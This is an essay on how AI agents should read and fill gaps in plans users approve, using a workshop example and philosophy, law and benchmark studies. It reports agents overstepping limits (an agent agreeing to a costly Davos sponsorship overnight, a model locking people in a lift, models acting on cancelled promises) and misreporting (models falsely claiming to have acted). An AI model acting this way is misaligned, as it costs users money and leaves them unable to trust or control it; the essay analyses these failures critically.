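An agent with this kind of permission has to avoid details that conflict with what the approver wants, but it cannot know everything she wants. Suppose she plans to catch a six o'clock train on the day of the workshop and hasn't mentioned it. The agent schedules the closing discussion, which she is chairing, for half past five. The agent's plans are consistent given its beliefs, and hers were consistent given her own, but nobody could carry out both. Bratman first stated the norm of consistency for the plans and beliefs of a single planner, so neither party has violated it.

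Means-end coherence also assumes that whoever has the end looks for the means. When one party has the end and another is assigned the work, each may wait for the other. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes simulated helicopter pilots, built for military training, that failed in this way. A company of helicopters halted and sent a scout ahead, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. In another exercise, the commander broke off a fight and flew home without its company. Tambe attributes such failures to the pilots' design, which represented each pilot's own activities but not the goals it shared with the team.

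Stability also changes, because the burden of reopening a plan falls mostly on the planner when the plan is her own, but on the approver and her speakers when an agent reopens the date. What the approver and the agent owe each other depends on the kind of relation her approval created.

### Permission, instruction and delegation

If approval is only a permission, it creates very few duties. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) models this authority as a "delegation envelope". The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists conditions that narrow a delegation, such as an expiry date or a limit on how far agents may pass it along. These limits define what the agent may do, but they don't oblige it to do any of it. An agent that gets approval for the workshop and then misses every booking deadline has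 stayed inside its envelope. The approver owes little either. She can't fairly complain about a booking she permitted, but she can withdraw the permission at any time.

An instruction also gives the agent a goal. The agent must then work out how to achieve it in time, without changing what the user has already decided, and she must give the agent whatever it needs to comply, such as a signature or an answer to a question. But an instruction covers only what she asked for, so an agent can follow it exactly and still make her miss her train.

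In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguished closed from open delegation. In closed delegation, the approver specifies the task completely, as in "Reserve six rooms at this hotel for these two nights." In open delegation, she gives the agent a goal or an incomplete plan, as in "Find the speakers somewhere to stay." The agent's duty to seek means applies mainly to open delegation. In closed delegation, the approver has already found the means, so she is more answerable for whether they suit her ends.

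Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguished levels of help an agent can give. The examples below assume that the approver asked for the €4,000 hotel, which has no step-free access.

| Degree of help | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what she delegated | Books the €4,000 hotel |
| Overhelp | What she delegated, and more | Books it and arranges taxis from the station |
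| Critical help | Achieves the result by changing the task | Books the €7,000 hotel because it has step-free access |
| Overcritical help | Changes the task and also does more | Books the €7,000 hotel and arranges taxis |
| Hypercritical help | Serves an interest she had not considered, in place of the task | Books no hotel and moves the workshop online because she is overworked |

Literal help would leave one speaker unable to get into the hotel, which is a good reason not to always want it. Critical help avoids that problem, but it replaces something the approver had settled, and an agent that is free to correct her mistakes can also change choices that were not mistakes. Under closed delegation, the first duty of an agent that notices the steps seems to be to warn her, rather than to choose a different hotel.

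Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the law on contractors to decide who is liable when an AI agent chooses bad means. An employer who controls how the work is done is liable for an employee's negligence, but someone who specifies only the result generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's methods. Yao likens open delegation to hiring a contractor, and argues that liability for harmful or financially binding means should fall on the company that built or deployed the agent, and not automatically on the user. The analogy is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a human contractor, can't be sued, so Yao has to assign liability to the company behind it.

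### Shared intention and mesh

Bratman extended his theory to people acting together in the essay *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) and in later work. *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* quotes his conditions for two people to intend a joint activity, J. In outline, they are:

1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
2. Each of us intends that we J because of both intentions, in accordance with them, and by way of subplans that mesh.
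3. All of this is common knowledge between us: each of us knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh when both parties can carry them out together. In the 1992 essay, two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it red and the other blue. Each knows about the conflict, and neither will give way. As *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) explains, this conflict stops their work from counting as a shared cooperative activity, even if both of them do paint the house. Subplans don't have to be identical to mesh, though. If one painter wants cheap paint and the other wants to buy from a particular shop, they can buy the shop's cheapest paint.

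Each party intends that their subplans mesh, and this intention also covers subplans that nobody has formed yet, which suits a partial plan. Mesh doesn't require either party to know everything the other is doing. In an example from *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality*, Cindy and Bert are publishing a book together. Cindy chooses the font size, and Bert, who doesn't care about fonts, decides on the punctuation. Likewise, an approver and an agent can share an intention to hold the workshop even if the approver never looks at the agent's search for caterers.

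If approval begins a shared intention, the agent must do more than comply. It must aim at choices that fit with the approver's part in the workshop, so it has to find out what her part is and adjust when it changes. Her train home is arguably not part of the workshop, so the requirement that their subplans mesh may not cover it, but the requirement that her own intentions be consistent does. Once she intends the workshop to go ahead by way of the agent's subplans as well as her own, she cannot rationally also intend a journey that those subplans rule out. She has to change her train or tell the agent about it. For the same reason, she cannot rationally intend to spend the hotel money on something else. Bratman's 1992 essay adds that each party must be committed to supporting the other's efforts, so if the college will accept only her signature, she owes it to the agent to sign.

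Yao describes a case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, in which the subplans did not mesh. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his end, but it clashed with what he could afford. In Yao's analysis, it was never part of a shared plan of means. Yao would require an agent to describe any irreversible or financially serious step and get confirmation before taking it.

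Yao doesn't think current AI systems really share intentions with anyone. They adjust to feedback and break goals into steps, which gives users a "functional illusion" of a partner and leads them to supervise less. But the planning theory identifies intentions largely by what they do, such as prompting reasoning about means and ruling out conflicting options, so an agent whose internal states did the same might meet the first two conditions. Common knowledge is harder, because the approver usually can't tell which commitments the agent is still keeping.

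Deborah Tollefsen proposed a looser version of that condition to fit young children, who lack a robust understanding of other minds. As *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group activity* explains, she replaced common knowledge with joint perception, in which both parties can perceive the intentions. A written plan that approver and agent can both consult might do something similar for the parts it contains. But as *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out, writing a goal down doesn't ensure that people and agents interpret it compatibly or that it stays up to date.

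### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together involves obligations from the start. *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention* (Rachar 2021) quotes her example, in which Heinrich is out for a walk with Andrea when he claps his hand to his brow, says "Oh No!" and walks rapidly away. Gilbert says Andrea is entitled to rebuke him because the two have a joint commitment. According to *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, two people form a joint commitment when each expresses willingness to do their part under conditions of common knowledge. They share a single commitment rather than having one each, so neither can cancel it alone, as *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* notes.

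Bratman's counterexample is also a walk, in which two people run into each other at 65th Street on Fifth Avenue, chat as they go, and part at 59th Street. They walked together intentionally, but Bratman finds it strained to insist that either was obligated to the other.

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked participants in experiments about versions of the Fifth Avenue walk. The more people judged that the two characters were walking together, the more they judged that one should notify the other before leaving. Judgements that the leaver needed permission didn't follow this pattern and appeared to depend on an explicit promise. Participants saw a duty to notify even when one burglar abandoned another who was breaking into a cash-machine booth. Rachar says these results show how people understand acting together but cannot establish what they owe each other.

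Applied literally, Gilbert's rule would bar the approver from cancelling the workshop without the agent's agreement. Hardly anyone would want to use such an agent. But Gilbert allows for special background understandings, and one could be that the approver may cancel at any time. The agent would still not be free to drop the workshop if it found something better to do.

Rachar explains the difference between notice and permission with two principles from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something must do it unless that person releases them. Someone who has merely led another to rely on them must take reasonable steps to prevent significant losses, and a timely warning may be enough. An agent that tells the approver "I will book the venue by Friday" has given an assurance, so it needs her release. An agent that has simply started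 work on an approved plan may have led her to stop looking at venues herself, and it owes her a warning while she can still find a venue. Such reliance doesn't need explicit words. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* observes that bodily cues and nuances of conversation can produce a sense of commitment without any assurance.

It is harder to say what reliance requires of the approver, since an agent presumably loses nothing if she abandons the workshop without telling it. But the hotel holding rooms and the speakers who have booked trains do lose something. She owes them notice, and she has to tell the agent so that it can pass the news on.

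Abraham Roth's account, which Rachar also discusses, fits an approved plan better than it fits most shared walks. Roth thinks one person can act directly on another's intention without first deliberating about whether to adopt it. The owner of the intention then has some authority over how the other person carries it out. An agent organising an approved workshop is in much the same position, because it doesn't consider whether the workshop is a good idea. On this view, an approver who says "not that hotel" is directing an activity that is still hers, so the agent shouldn't treat her objection as a breach of their agreement. In return, she shouldn't undermine the conclusions on which the agent is acting. Rachar objects that these commitments last only as long as the intention to take part. Once the agent has dropped the workshop, Roth's account no longer explains why it should tell her.

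### The hurried yes

Suppose the approver reads only the first two lines of a forty-line plan before approving it, and the last line puts the closing dinner on a ferry.

By Bratman's conditions, she and the agent may share an intention to hold the workshop, if an agent can share one. She intends it and knows that the agent is working on it. They don't share an intention to hold the dinner on a ferry, since she has no such intention and there is no common knowledge of one. Her approval may still have committed her to trying to make her plans mesh with the agent's, so when she discovers the ferry, she should work out a dinner with the agent rather than ignore its plan.

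Gilbert's conditions are easier to meet. The parties need only express willingness, and she holds that even people who agree under coercion can become jointly committed, so haste alone wouldn't prevent joint commitment. But the willingness has to be common knowledge, and it has to be for something in particular. If the agent logged that the user approved the plan four seconds after it appeared, the agent has good evidence that the user did not read to the end. It is then hard to maintain that both parties knew the user was willing to dine on a ferry.

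Formal models of teamwork can miss this distinction. In the protocol that Tambe uses, one agent requests a joint goal and the others confirm or refuse. Once all have confirmed, the joint commitment exists, however little thought they gave it. But partners in a joint commitment must also tell each other when their goal lapses, and the protocol extends this duty to the requesting agent from the moment it asks, before anyone has confirmed. If an agent proposes a hall and an hour later sees someone else book it, the agent should withdraw the proposal before the approver says yes.

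*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) suggests that time pressure may make people delegate more or inspect less afterwards. It also argues that broad delegation followed by timely recovery may be better oversight than narrow delegation that nobody inspects. Hurried approval could therefore become a shared intention if the approver goes back to the plan, answers the agent's questions and corrects what she dislikes. If she never looks at the plan again, she has probably given little more than permission.

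### SharedPlans and the right to fill them in

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a theory of collaboration, SharedPlans, in which a group's plan normally starts with gaps. They set out a full version in 1996. It doesn't rely on a joint state of mind. Each member has ordinary intentions to do things, along with a further attitude called "intending that", which is directed at what the other members or the whole group will do. Lochbaum, in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, lists what a group needs for a full SharedPlan:

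- The members mutually believe in a recipe, which is a set of actions and constraints that together amount to doing the job.
- For each action that one member will do alone, somebody intends to do it, believes they can, and has a full plan for it.
- For each action that several members will do together, those members believe they can do it and have a full SharedPlan for it.
- The group mutually believes that these arrangements are in place, and every member intends that whoever is doing each action succeeds.

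Roughly, a group that meets only some of these requirements has a partial SharedPlan. The recipe may be incomplete, there may be nobody to do some action, or the members may lack the necessary mutual beliefs. Tambe calls the full version a limiting case that teams in changing surroundings may never reach. But even a full plan doesn't require everyone to know everything. For example, the approver has to believe that the agent can book a hotel, but doesn't have to know how.

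"Intending that" gives both parties a reason to fill gaps in the plan. If the plan contains a venue, a hotel and a caterer but nobody is assigned to invite the speakers, the agent should offer to do it or ask the approver to. According to Tambe, a member who intends that the team do something, and believes that some information would enable it, will also pass that information on unless this conflicts with earlier commitments. So an approver who knows that a speaker uses a wheelchair, and realises that the agent doesn't know this, ought to tell it, though permission alone would not have given her that duty.

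She may not realise what the agent lacks, in which case the agent has to ask. Lochbaum analyses a conversation in which an expert guides an apprentice through repairing an air compressor. When told to remove the flywheel, the apprentice asks how, because he lacks a recipe. When told to loosen two screws, he finds only one and asks where the other is, because he cannot identify something the recipe mentions. Lochbaum adds that what counts as identifying something depends on the purpose. A postal address identifies John's house for someone sending a letter, but a visitor may need to know that it is the only yellow house on Cherry Street. For the workshop, the hotel's name and price are enough to make a payment, but not to determine whether a particular speaker can get in.

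It is less clear when the agent's own choices become part of the shared plan. *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* objects to an early definition of partial shared plans under which an action belongs to the plan only if both parties believe that it contributes to the goal. An approver who doesn't know about a booking has no belief about what it contributes, so that definition would exclude most of what the agent did. *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* keeps the agreed plan separate from proposed additions, which the other party evaluates and may modify. This protects the approver well, but delegating the workshop would save her little work if she had to evaluate every hotel booking and sandwich order.

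Grosz and Luke Hunsberger address this problem in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* (2006) by requiring a group to develop its plan through decision procedures that the group has authorised. A procedure can be a vote, a discussion, or leaving the decision to one member. If the approver has agreed that the agent will choose the hotel, its choice binds them both, even if she has never heard of the hotel. If they agreed to choose the venue together, the agent may not book the college on its own, however well the college fits the budget.

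The requirement also restricts the approver. If she has left the hotel to the agent, she shouldn't quietly book another one herself, because the speakers would end up with two sets of rooms. If she wants to take the decision back, she should do so openly. She should also be open about changing something already settled, such as the date, since changing it is as much a decision about the plan as choosing it was. It is also easier to ask who had the authority to decide a detail than to ask whether she accepted it. In practice, though, few people who approve an agent's plan mention procedures, so both parties have to infer how far the agent's discretion extends.

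### Promises agents make, and who can release them

An agent often answers an approval with a promise, such as "I'll check on Thursday that the hotel has confirmed." Many agents run only when a user writes to them, so nothing will happen on Thursday. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. They tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. With no tools and no information about their own runtime, four open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model. But all five models sometimes made a promise they could have kept and didn't call the tool needed to keep it.

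If the open-weight models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them when they would run cut their failures nearly in half, but it made no difference if they had a scheduler. The agent's duty to seek a means of keeping its promise therefore begins as soon as it makes the promise. It has to schedule Thursday's check immediately or tell the approver that she will have to do the check herself.

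When several people share an agent, it also has to keep track of whom it made each promise to. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that only the person who received the promise, someone she names, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent from it. A manager can't cancel a promise made to the approver merely by outranking her.

Wei and colleagues tested six models in scripted workplace chats where the assistant promised a team member to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and then somebody cancelled. With no policy in the prompt, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the requester cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then made the booking a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never carried out a promise the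 requester had directly cancelled, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When the requester cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague in at least 67% of runs.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise led the two larger models to consult the requester instead of dropping the promise. It didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out promises the requester had already cancelled. Reminding models whom they had made the promise to didn't help either, and made this error more common in three of the four models tested. The models needed a record of whether the promise still stood, and when they kept one themselves, the error disappeared in four of five models. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna's accuracy rose to 83%, from 49%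 with the policy alone.

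## By what standard should the open parts be read?

An approver and her agent may agree about what she accepted but disagree about what it covered. Suppose the plan said "a hotel for the speakers" and the agent booked one for €4,000 that a speaker who uses a wheelchair cannot enter. A defeasible permission lets the agent fill in details unless they conflict with something the approver wants. But the agent could judge the booking by the plan's wording, its purpose, what the approver had in mind, or what the evidence suggested she had in mind, and these standards can give different answers.

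### Four readings of one booking

The €4,000 hotel fits the plan's wording because it has rooms for the speakers and is within budget. Both parties can check the wording, and neither can change it afterwards. Following the wording also restrains an agent that has a clever theory about what the approver really needs.

But words are often less definite than they seem. Someone could argue that a building one speaker can't enter is not a hotel "for the speakers". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which the language model GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. After hearing that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the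 lift to keep them safe. It later released them because it judged that longer confinement would do more harm than good, so the word "harm" was loose enough to support both decisions.

Under the absurdity doctrine, as He and colleagues explain, American courts may disregard or modify a provision if applying it literally would lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse. Booking a speaker into a hotel they can't enter seems absurd enough to qualify, but only to someone who knows the speaker uses a wheelchair.

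The purpose of the booking is to give the speakers somewhere to sleep, so a reading by purpose excludes the €4,000 hotel, even if neither the approver nor the agent knows why it is unsuitable. But purposes come in chains. The hotel is for the speakers' stay, the stay is for the workshop, and the workshop may be for the approver's career. An agent that follows this chain far enough could justify cancelling the workshop and writing her a grant application instead. A reading by purpose therefore has to stop somewhere, and it is usually safest to stop at the nearest purpose that explains the step.

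What the approver had in mind is harder to determine. She may never have thought about access when she approved the plan, in which case her actual thoughts neither include nor exclude the €4,000 hotel. If what she would have said also counts, she would have rejected the hotel, but the standard then depends on a conversation that never took place. Her answer might also depend on how the question was worded. She might respond differently to "Should every speaker be able to get into the hotel?" than to "Would you spend another €3,000 on the hotel?"

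Under the evidence standard, the answer depends on what the agent had noticed or should have checked. In this table, the approver's mind includes what she would have said if asked:

| Situation | Wording | Purpose | Approver's mind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the €4,000 hotel, and nothing it could reasonably check mentions a wheelchair | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
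| It books the €4,000 hotel, although the speaker's registration form mentions the wheelchair | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The form mentions the wheelchair, but the speaker has privately told the approver that they will stay with a friend | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| It books the €7,000 hotel, unaware that the approver has privately resolved never to use that hotel again | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

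Someone who thinks the agent lacked permission in the first situation can still excuse it because its mistake was honest. The difference between permission and excuse matters because if the approver permitted the booking, she owes the cancellation fee, but if the agent is only excused for booking without permission, she can reasonably expect the company behind it to help put things right.

### Intention, communication and evidence

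Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) asks which actions a person permits by giving consent. The answer might depend on what she intended, what she managed to communicate, or the evidence about how to interpret what she did.

Reading the open parts by the approver's intentions fits the purpose of consent, which is supposed to give people control over what others do to them and with their property. It also prevents anyone from turning a careless phrase of hers into permission for something she never wanted. But her private resolution about the €7,000 hotel would then make the agent's booking unpermitted, although the agent had no way to discover that resolution. A defender of this view can coherently say that the agent acted without permission but isn't to blame. Even so, an agent could take every reasonable care and still be unable to tell what it was permitted to do.

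On a communication view, permission extends only as far as the approver gets her meaning across. Her resolution no longer counts, since she told nobody. But communication can also fail because the listener is at fault. Suppose she writes "somewhere everyone can get into" and the agent skips the message. She hasn't communicated this restriction, yet it would be strange if the agent's carelessness allowed it to do more.

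Dougherty concludes that the scope of consent depends on certain evidence about how to interpret it. He starts from the idea that people can justify their behaviour to someone by appealing to that person's consent. On his view, consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how others should act. Such evidence helps with both problems, because the approver can point to the message the agent skipped, and the agent can point out that nothing suggested she objected to the €7,000 hotel.

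The evidential view also explains why it was wrong to book the €4,000 hotel when the speaker had secretly arranged to stay with a friend. The agent ignored the registration form and was lucky. If the approver's intention determines what was permitted, she can't complain that the agent lacked permission. On the evidential view it did lack permission, and she can object to the risk it took with her guest even though nobody suffered. This verdict seems better because she has to decide whether to trust the same agent with next year's hotel.

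It is harder to say how much evidence the agent should gather. A workable limit is what the approver would expect a careful helper to consult for this decision, which includes the speakers' registration forms but not her messages to her sister. Few people would expect a human assistant to read ten years of correspondence before reserving some rooms, but an AI agent might do it in minutes. If everything the agent could read counted as available evidence, nearly every mistake would become an unpermitted act, and the agent would have a reason to go through the approver's private letters.

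### What the agent understands when it acts

American law already uses a test of this kind for people who act on behalf of others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, calls the person who gives authority the principal. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct indicate, as the agent reasonably understands them and the principal's objectives when deciding how to act. This authority also covers acts necessary or incidental to those objectives, such as paying the booking fee when reserving a hotel room.

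*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the test with an assistant who is told to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS would cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency, the lack of direction and how commonly people use it. The employer may have preferred to save $75, but the assistant had little reason to think so.

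The section ranks the standards. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. For example, if the agent knows that she calls any place with beds a "hotel", it may book a guest house, even though the dictionary defines "hotel" more narrowly. If the agent doesn't know what she means, the test is how a reasonable person in its position would interpret her in context, including circumstances of which the agent has notice. Wording and purpose then matter as evidence.

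The agent must also hold the belief it relies on. Desai and Riedl quote a comment to the section under which an agent has no authority if it didn't think the principal had authorised the act, or had no reasonable grounds for thinking so. An agent that booked the €4,000 hotel expecting the approver to object would have no authority under this test, even if she turned out not to mind.

Whether the agent has authority to make a booking can depend on when it books. Suppose the approver accepts the plan on Monday and the speaker's form arrives on Wednesday. If the agent books the €4,000 hotel on Tuesday after reasonable checks, it has authority to do so, and the form doesn't retroactively remove that authority. If it waits until Thursday, it no longer has authority to choose that hotel, even though the plan's text is the same and the approver may not have seen the form. A test based on what she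 had in mind on Monday would treat the two bookings alike.

This timing also protects the agent from being judged in hindsight. According to Desai and Riedl, a principal who grants wide discretion may later regret it but is still bound by what the agent reasonably did. The agent must keep interpreting its instructions, because even detailed ones leave it to decide what to do when the time comes.

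*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't name the platform, the kinds of transaction or the customers the agent may target. Under the Restatement, a human agent should "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done", and in some circumstances must ask. Kolt takes a further constraint from Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement. An agent's duty of loyalty guides how it reads its instructions, so it may not exploit a gap to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. If the agent's operator earned a commission from the €4,000 hotel, the agent couldn't use the gap in the plan to justify preferring that hotel.

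This test is hard to apply to software because, as Kolt points out, it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". The registration form might be in a folder the agent can open, but not in the text its language model is processing when it picks the hotel. It seems right to count the form anyway if a careful assistant would have opened it, because otherwise a developer could widen an agent's authority by giving it a worse memory.

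*AI Agents are not ready* makes the more basic objection that agency law's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience presuppose judgment and self-protective motives, which AI agents lack. Loyalty is especially doubtful when training, the provider's policies and hidden instructions all shape what the agent does. This is a serious objection to relying on legal duties to control an AI agent, but it has less force against borrowing the test of interpretation. A court or an approver can still ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have understood, even if the agent has no self-protective motives. Desai and Riedl likewise treat agency law as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and reject applying it directly to AI agents.

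### Discretion and trust

Reasonable people can still differ over how freely to read a plan. Scott Shapiro addresses this in *Legality* (2011), which extends Bratman's theory from individual plans to legal systems and treats legal activity as a form of social planning. Plans are useful because they settle questions that people would otherwise have to keep debating, so a method of interpretation undermines the plan if it requires the interpreter to reopen those questions.

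On Shapiro's account, a legal system settles, among other things, how far to trust the people who run it. The more trust the system's makers showed, the more discretion an interpreter should have. To choose an interpretive method, one first works out what competence and character each method demands of its users. One then looks at the system's design for signs of its makers' aims and of how much they trusted its officials. The right method best serves those aims, given that degree of trust. For example, if a constitution divides power among many officials and has them check one another, that counts against a method that works only when judges are exceptionally wise.

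An approver's instructions also suggest how much she trusts the agent. If she writes "Look after the speakers, you know what they need", she has given it a good deal of room to act on its own idea of her interests, and an agent that knows about the wheelchair should book the €7,000 hotel and get on with the work. If she caps every booking, asks for two quotes and wants to see each receipt, she has given it little room, and it should probably tell her about the steps and ask before spending the extra €3,000. A strict reading still doesn't allow it to book the cheaper hotel without mentioning the steps, because distrusting an agent's judgment doesn't mean wanting it to ignore what it knows.

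Shapiro's argument is most interesting when the agent is more capable than the approver. Suppose the agent has compared thousands of visits by academics and correctly concludes that her speakers would be happier in serviced flats. Flats would serve the plan's purpose, but on Shapiro's account neither that nor the agent's better knowledge entitles it to book them. It needs some sign that she trusted it to judge what kind of lodging to use. If she left it only the choice between hotels, what it knows gives it a reason to suggest flats and wait for her answer.

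That has a drawback, since she may be asleep when someone else takes the last flat. But trust depends on character as well as competence, and skill at finding flats is poor evidence of good character. A more capable agent that doesn't share her aims can do more damage with the same discretion, and she is less able to notice. If the agent could expand its own discretion whenever it judged itself the better decision-maker, her limits would constrain it least when its decisions were hardest for her to check.

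An agent's superior skill can legitimately widen its discretion when the approver is relying on that skill. Kolt quotes DeMott's observation that a principal may deliberately leave instructions vague, believing that the agent's better training will put it in a better position to decide later. An approver who says "You choose, you know this city" has done this. The agent may then use everything it knows about the city's hotels, but it still may not change the city.

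Shapiro's approach needs adjusting for plans that AI agents write themselves. The makers of a constitution write it for others to interpret, whereas an agent often drafts the plan it will later interpret. If the agent wrote the line "The agent will use its best judgment about lodging," the line is weaker evidence of the approver's trust than if she had written it herself. A maxim of contract law for similar cases is to read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. An agent would do better to judge the approver's trust by what she did, such as the spending limit she set or the accounts she let it use, than by phrases it wrote for her to approve.

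An approver can also trust an agent too much. If discretion follows the trust she actually placed in it, a persuasive but unreliable agent will get more discretion than it should. The Restatement's test offers some protection, because the agent must still read its instructions as a reasonable person in its position would, however much latitude it has.

### Terms that nobody wrote

Even an approver who fully trusted an agent couldn't tell it everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the goals people give to AI systems with incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Contracts work anyway because the parties, and if necessary a court, fill the gaps with terms from outside the document.

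Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same job would walk around the vase, even if the employment contract didn't cover vases either. The worker knows that breaking the employer's things is unacceptable, and general social norms in effect add that term to the contract.

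*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies this argument to language models. It describes a contract as an action paired with a reward, which the developer can specify for only some of the situations the model will meet. The model therefore needs outside frameworks to resolve what the contract leaves ambiguous. For example, recommending a bar for the evening may answer a user's question well by the standards of one country but badly by those of a country where alcohol is prohibited.

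Norms can fill a gap in a plan in two ways. First, a norm can be evidence of what the approver wants. Most organisers expect all their speakers to be able to get into the hotel, so this approver probably does too. This use belongs to the evidential standard, and she can defeat the inference by saying that the speaker has other arrangements. Second, a norm can apply regardless of what she wants. If she told the agent she didn't care whether the speaker could get in, most people would still think it wrong to leave them outside. The agent would then have a reason to object, but it couldn't honestly claim to be interpreting her plan.

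An agent can fill gaps with norms only if it can tell what the norms are. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated places such as a café and a clothing store. The agent entered as a newcomer and had 200 steps to work out a hidden rule while running its own errands among other characters. The 50 rules were arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so that no model could know them from training. A red cross marked anyone who broke the rule. Afterwards, the agent had to complete new errands without breaking it.

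The language models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best of them finished the errands without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. Models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving a red cross, but they had trouble learning from the behaviour of others and the crosses others received. This would be a problem for an approver, because an agent that learns her department's customs only from reprimands has to make a wrong booking first.

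Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a different weakness. They had a newcomer join a group of models debating exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as putting a particular symbol in every message, and replied "No response" to anyone else. Remembering earlier debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, but the results varied greatly with the rule and the model.

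When the group also had harmless habits that it didn't enforce, the newcomer copied those too. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also had to include a second symbol and two odd words. It kept copying such habits even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. An agent that studied the records of earlier workshops might similarly conclude that every venue must have step-free access and that lunch must come from the same sandwich shop, without seeing that only one was required.

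Both experiments used arbitrary rules, so they provide little evidence about norms that models have already learned in training. Step-free access for a guest in a wheelchair is a familiar expectation, and a capable model given the registration form should be able to meet it easily. The results are more worrying for local customs, such as a department's refusal to hold events on the evening of its weekly seminar. An approver who depends on such a custom should write it into the plan.

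### What two developers tell their models

Developers of language models also have to say how their models should read requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, so a single word would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantial rewriting would be too liberal.

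The constitution distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals and their "background desiderata", which are standards they expect an answer to meet but might not think to mention. For the workshop, the immediate desire is a hotel within budget, the final goal is a successful event, and access is a background standard that an approver may leave unstated. Claude should look for the "most plausible interpretation" of what the person wants, which is close to the evidential standard. It should not assume too much about what they "really" want, which limits readings based on purpose.

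Two of the document's coding examples apply to an approver who has named the €4,000 hotel herself. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with the way a user wants something fixed, it can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. By analogy, it should tell the approver about the steps and let her choose the hotel. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they list asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks as a way of being unhelpful. They leave Claude to judge which requests are ambiguous and which are simple.

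OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, relies more on agreement in advance. The September 2025 version added a section on working with high autonomy. Under that section, the assistant should stay within a scope that the user has understood and confirmed. The scope covers which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects and costs are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. It also needs a time limit or an equivalent, after which the assistant stops pursuing the goal. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, the assistant is expected to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

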